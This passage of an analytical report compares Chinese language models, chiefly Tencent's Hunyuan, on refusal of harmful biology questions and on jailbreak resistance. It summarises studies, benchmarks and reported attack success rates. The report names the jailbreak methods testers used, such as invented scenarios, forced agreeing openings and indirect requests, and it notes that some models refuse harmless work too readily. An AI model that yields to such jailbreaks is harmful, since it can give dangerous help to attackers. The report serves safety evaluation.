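Remler also overstates his case in places. He writes that Chinese developers have "done nothing to address" biological risks, shortly after crediting two of them with high refusal rates. He also claims that no Chinese model's technical paper mentions testing for such risks, but cites only two pages, on Zhipu's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The refusal figures come from Concordia AI and don't depend on these claims.

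### Why did refusals fall in the first place?

Remler attributes the fall itself to the move to reasoning models, an explanation with more support. Training a model to work through hard problems may weaken its earlier tendency to refuse, unless the developer repeats the safety training. Harmful output also surged when CAICT attacked a Chinese reasoning model, which supports this explanation. CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, also found that 6 percent of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, according to ChinAI. CAICT called this a new type of content security risk. The finding concerned content safety, not biology, but it shows that a model's intermediate steps can themselves contain problematic text.

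Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi K2 Thinking is a reasoning model and refuses most harmful biology questions. Tencent may have skipped a round of safety training, or deliberately loosened a model that refused too much. Loosening can have a legitimate purpose, since drugs and toxins involve much of the same science. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* warns that a model that refuses whenever it is in doubt can frustrate students and doctors and delay useful research. A model could reach a 98 percent refusal rate on harmful questions by refusing most biology questions. But a developer that wanted to help legitimate researchers would have no reason to let the rate fall to 6 percent on questions chosen for being harmful.

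Part of the fall could also come from how the testers accessed the models. Remler doesn't explain whether Concordia AI tested Hunyuan through Tencent's online service or on downloaded weights. Filters on an online service can greatly affect how often requests are refused. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, every version with the full public safeguards refused the screening requests, even during the period when the early variant without the separate filters rarely did. If Concordia AI tested the earlier Hunyuan model through a filtered service and the later one without filters, the drop would exaggerate the change in the model itself.

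SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that a model may also respond differently to the same biology prompts on different days. SecureBio tested models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November 2026, using 542 prompts written by specialists. Most scores barely changed. The largest change it pointed out was in how often one Anthropic model answered harmless questions, which rose from about 37 to 57 percent. Given shifts of that size, small gaps between companies may not be meaningful, but the shifts are far too small to explain a fall of 92 percentage points.

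### Refusals and real danger

A model that doesn't refuse may still be of little use to an attacker, because its answer may be wrong, too vague to follow, or no better than a textbook. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute notes that compliance in its own jailbreak tests does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Hunyuan did not refuse 94 questions in Concordia AI's test, so it gave harmful help on at most 94, and possibly far fewer.

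Even developers with full access to their models find the danger hard to judge. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) discusses Anthropic's decision to turn on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, a step the company called "precautionary and provisional". The protections are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological and similar weapons. Outsiders know less about Hunyuan. Remler reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 percent on a test of practical virology, against an average of 22.6 percent for human virologists. He gives no capability result for Hunyuan, so his figures show that its refusals fell sharply but not how good its answers were.

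High refusal rates also protect less when a company releases a model's weights, because further training can remove even strong safeguards at little cost, as Remler notes. Refusal training still helps against casual misuse, because most people will use the model without modifying it. Against a determined attacker, it matters more whether the model has the dangerous knowledge at all.

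## Academic tests of Hunyuan's resistance to jailbreaks

*Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng et al., March 2025) tested DeepSeek's models and five other Chinese language models, including Hunyuan-turbo, on the same questions. Hunyuan-turbo gave unsafe answers to 1.9 percent of the jailbreak prompts, one of Hunyuan's best safety results. DeepSeek-V3 gave unsafe answers to nearly all the prompts in many categories.

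The nine authors work at Beihang University in Beijing, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and the AI security lab of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360. None lists an affiliation with a developer of the models they tested.

### How the study worked

The researchers wrote a set of 3,100 questions called CNSafe, in Chinese and English. They based it on the February 2024 technical standard that Chinese developers used for their own safety assessments, and took over its five categories:

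- violations of core socialist values, which include terrorism, violence, pornography and false information as well as subversion and separatism
- discrimination, for example by ethnicity, religion, gender, age or health
- commercial misconduct, such as copyright infringement and leaking trade secrets
- infringement of people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy
- unreliable answers in services where mistakes are dangerous, such as medical information

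They left the last category unscored because judging it takes specialist knowledge.

CNSafe_RT, the jailbreak version of CNSafe, adapts 1,000 questions from ten of the narrower subcategories. GPT-4 and similar models rewrote the questions as attacks, and safety experts refined them. The attacks used three well-known methods: placing the request inside an invented scenario, pushing the model to begin its answer by agreeing, and asking for the harmful content indirectly.

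OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged whether each answer was unsafe. People checked all of DeepSeek-V3's and DeepSeek-R1's answers to the jailbreak prompts, but only a sample of the other models' answers. Hunyuan's 1.9 percent therefore depends more on the automated judges than DeepSeek's results do. Using an Alibaba model to judge Alibaba's own models also risks bias, though it doesn't seem to have helped them much, since one of the two came last on the plain questions.

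### Hunyuan's results

The table gives attack success rates in percent. The averages weight the four scored categories equally. A dash means the study's text gives no jailbreak figure for the model.

| Model (developer) | Socialist values | Discrimination | Commercial misconduct | Rights | Average, plain questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max (Alibaba) | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.6 | – |
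| Hunyuan-turbo (Tencent) | 2.0 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Moonshot-v1-8k (Moonshot) | 2.5 | 14.3 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 6.3 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 12.4 | 6.1 | 9.3 | 95–100 in many categories |
| Doubao-1.5-pro (ByteDance) | 7.9 | 26.3 | 25.6 | 15.7 | 18.9 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.8 | 27.3 | 28.0 | 19.7 | 22.5 | typically 80–90 |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 21.8 | 36.2 | 25.6 | 22.6 | 26.6 | over 85 in nine categories |

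On the plain questions, Hunyuan had the lowest rate of unsafe answers of any model in three of the four categories. It came second to Qwen-Max overall only because it gave unsafe answers about twice as often as Qwen-Max in the discrimination category.

Hunyuan's lead was much larger on the jailbreak prompts. The study's text doesn't give averages for the other models that answer without reasoning first, only that DeepSeek-V3's average was 66.8 percent higher than theirs. If that means percentage points, as elsewhere in the study, then Hunyuan, Qwen-Max, Moonshot and Doubao together averaged at most about 33 percent, and the last three at most about 44 percent. Those three may also have resisted most of the attacks, but probably not nearly as well as Hunyuan.

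The DeepSeek rows in the table are for Chinese questions. DeepSeek did worse in English, where R1's average on the plain questions rose from 22.5 to 62.2 percent and V3's from 9.3 to 12.9 percent. The study doesn't specify which language it used for Hunyuan and the other comparison models. It was probably Chinese, because the study compares QwQ-32B's average with R1's Chinese average. So Hunyuan may have been much less safe in English.

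### Why was the jailbreak rate so low?

Hunyuan gave unsafe answers less often to jailbreak prompts (1.9 percent) than to direct questions (3.9 percent), which is odd because jailbreaks are meant to make a model less safe. Different questions may explain part of the gap, since the jailbreak set covers only ten subcategories and may include fewer of the discrimination questions on which Hunyuan did worst.

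However, other models have shown the same pattern. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers from 11.08 to 18.65 percent across all the systems it tested, but lowered it for three of them, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), the rate for Zhipu's GLM-4.7 fell from 3 to 2.4 percent. A likely reason is that well-known attacks have recognisable wording, which can alert a model or filter to a request it might otherwise have allowed.

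Tencent offered Hunyuan-turbo as an online service, so its filters may have blocked some prompts or answers. The study doesn't discuss this. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a safety test in Chinese from a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, suggests that filters can improve safety ratings. It graded complete systems, which may include filters, separately from bare models. Both complete systems earned "Very Good", but only one of the 13 bare models did. Two systems are too few to prove much, and MLCommons withheld the names of everything it graded.

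For someone using Tencent's own service, it hardly matters whether the model or a filter stops a harmful answer. But the downloadable Hunyuan models come without the service's filters, so the 1.9 percent figure is weak evidence of how well those models resist jailbreaks.

A low rate can also result from answers that are useless rather than safe. The researchers noticed that DeepSeek's image-reading model often produced strings of meaningless words, which the automated judge counted as safe, and they warned against mistaking a lack of ability for safety. They report no such problem with Hunyuan, but their measure doesn't distinguish a clear refusal from an evasive, confused or blocked answer. The study also doesn't test whether Hunyuan refuses harmless questions, so an overcautious model would have scored just as well.

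The attacks were also limited to a fixed set that used three methods, while a real attacker can keep changing a prompt until one works. None of the three methods spreads a request over a long conversation, a technique that several of the same authors have studied elsewhere. Concordia AI's test used 31 jailbreak methods, and Hunyuan scored 80 or lower out of 100 at least once. The two tests use different scales, but this result makes it unlikely that Hunyuan resists jailbreaks in general as well as it resisted these.

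Still, Hunyuan's result is impressive for attacks this simple. Invented scenarios and leading openings still worked on many models more than a year later. Shen (2026), in the China Science Daily report *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布*, describes a test of 38 Chinese and foreign models by the data company Dongbi and the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. The testers used 313 high-risk questions about science and technology. Direct requests succeeded 7.6 percent of the time, disguised scenarios 51.3 percent and leading openings 43.4 percent. Shen doesn't name the models, so it isn't clear whether Hunyuan was one of them.

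### What the questions leave out

CNSafe mostly tests content safety, which Tencent already had to check under Chinese rules. A good score shows that Tencent did that work well, and apparently better than ByteDance or DeepSeek, but not that it did more than the rules require.

None of the 29 scored subcategories covers biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The closest are promotion of terrorism and danger to health. Hunyuan's good result here is therefore consistent with the later fall in its refusals of biological requests. Tencent could have trained the model, or its filters, thoroughly on the subjects that regulators check and much less on laboratory methods.

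When models did answer in Dongbi's test, 55.1 percent of their answers were both highly reliable and at high risk of misuse. Scientific questions need separate treatment because instructions for something dangerous do more harm when they are correct, while an offensive joke does roughly the same harm whether or not its facts are right. CNSafe's attack success rate counts both as unsafe answers, without distinguishing between them.

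### Political questions

Hunyuan scored 2 percent on core socialist values, the lowest of the seven models, which probably means that it rarely gave politically prohibited answers in Chinese. But only some of the category's eight subcategories, such as subversion, separatism and harm to the nation, are clearly political. The others include terrorism, violence and ethnic hatred, which most developers anywhere would want their models to avoid.

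The same number can therefore be good or bad. Refusing to help someone incite ethnic violence makes a model safer by almost any standard, but refusing to discuss criticism of the government makes it safer only by the standard's definition, and a reader who cares about free expression would count that against it. The study also doesn't report how Hunyuan avoided unsafe answers on political subjects. It may have declined to answer, changed the subject or repeated the official position, as Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models did when Colville asked them about Uyghur culture.

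The language of a question can matter a lot. DeepSeek R1's rate in this category was 14.8 percent in Chinese and 59.5 percent in English. Its developers may have concentrated their safety training on Chinese, the language of the regulator and most of their domestic users. If Tencent did the same, Hunyuan would be less restrictive on political questions in English, but also less safe on terrorism and violence.

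### Would a newer Hunyuan do as well?

The result is more than a year and a half old, and Tencent has replaced the model. The exact version tested is also uncertain, because the researchers list it as "Hunyuan-turbo-latest", a name that normally refers to whichever version a company currently offers. Nobody can therefore be sure of repeating the test on the same model.

Jailbreak results can quickly go out of date, as DeepSeek's show. In March 2025, DeepSeek-V3 failed almost completely against simple jailbreaks. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, published in February 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsafe answers to only 9.6 percent of jailbreak prompts. The questions and attacks were different, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but a gap that large probably reflects some progress. A variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, had a rate of 45.3 percent. Since two versions of one model can differ that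 much, a figure for Hunyuan-turbo is a poor guide to how Hy4 would perform.

Ying and colleagues also found that reasoning models did worse, which is another reason for caution. On the plain questions, R1's rate was on average 31 percentage points higher than V3's across the two languages, and QwQ-32B had the highest average of the five comparison models. They think writing out the reasoning gives attackers more to exploit. Remler gives a similar explanation for the fall in Hunyuan's biological refusals. Hunyuan-turbo was a standard model without visible reasoning, so its result may not carry over to Tencent's later reasoning models.

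But the jailbreak results only partly support the study's claim that reasoning models also had markedly higher rates under attack. QwQ-32B did have markedly higher rates than Qwen-Max, but the two models differ in more than whether they reason. In the DeepSeek pair, the reasoning model, R1, was safer. It typically had rates of 80 to 90 percent on the Chinese prompts, while V3 often reached 95 to 100 percent. The study also doesn't specify whether the judges read only the final answer or the reasoning too. If they read both, a reasoning model had more text in which to produce something unsafe.

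The evidence that reasoning can weaken safeguards is therefore fairly good for direct questions and mixed for jailbreaks.

### Comparisons with Baidu and Zhipu

Ying and colleagues didn't test any models from Baidu or Zhipu, so their study doesn't show how Hunyuan compares with Baidu's ERNIE or Zhipu's GLM. GLM-4.7's 2.4 percent in *ForesightSafety Bench* isn't directly comparable to Hunyuan's 1.9 percent, because the two figures come from different questions and attacks.

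A larger commercial test did not include Tencent. Mitchell (2026), in *Telus Digital flags AI model safety gaps in benchmark*, reports that the technology services company TELUS Digital ran more than 620,000 adversarial tests on 34 models from ten providers, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Zhipu. The share of successful attacks ranged from 1.3 to 93 percent. Although Alibaba and ByteDance appear in both studies, their results can't be used for an indirect comparison because the tests took place more than a year apart and the companies released new models in between.

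MLCommons' Chinese-language benchmark could have provided a second result for a Hunyuan model from about the same time as the CNSafe study, and it covers weapons of mass destruction, which CNSafe does not. Hunyuan-TurboS-20250226, whose name suggests a version from 26 February 2025, was eligible. But MLCommons lists it as having opted out, along with models from xAI and NVIDIA, and explains that the providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked for their results to be omitted. It doesn't specify which applied to Tencent. A request to remove a finished result would look worse than a general ban on benchmarking in Tencent's terms of service, which would reveal little about the model. Such a request seems less likely, because MLCommons published the scores without names and a poor one would have done Tencent little damage.
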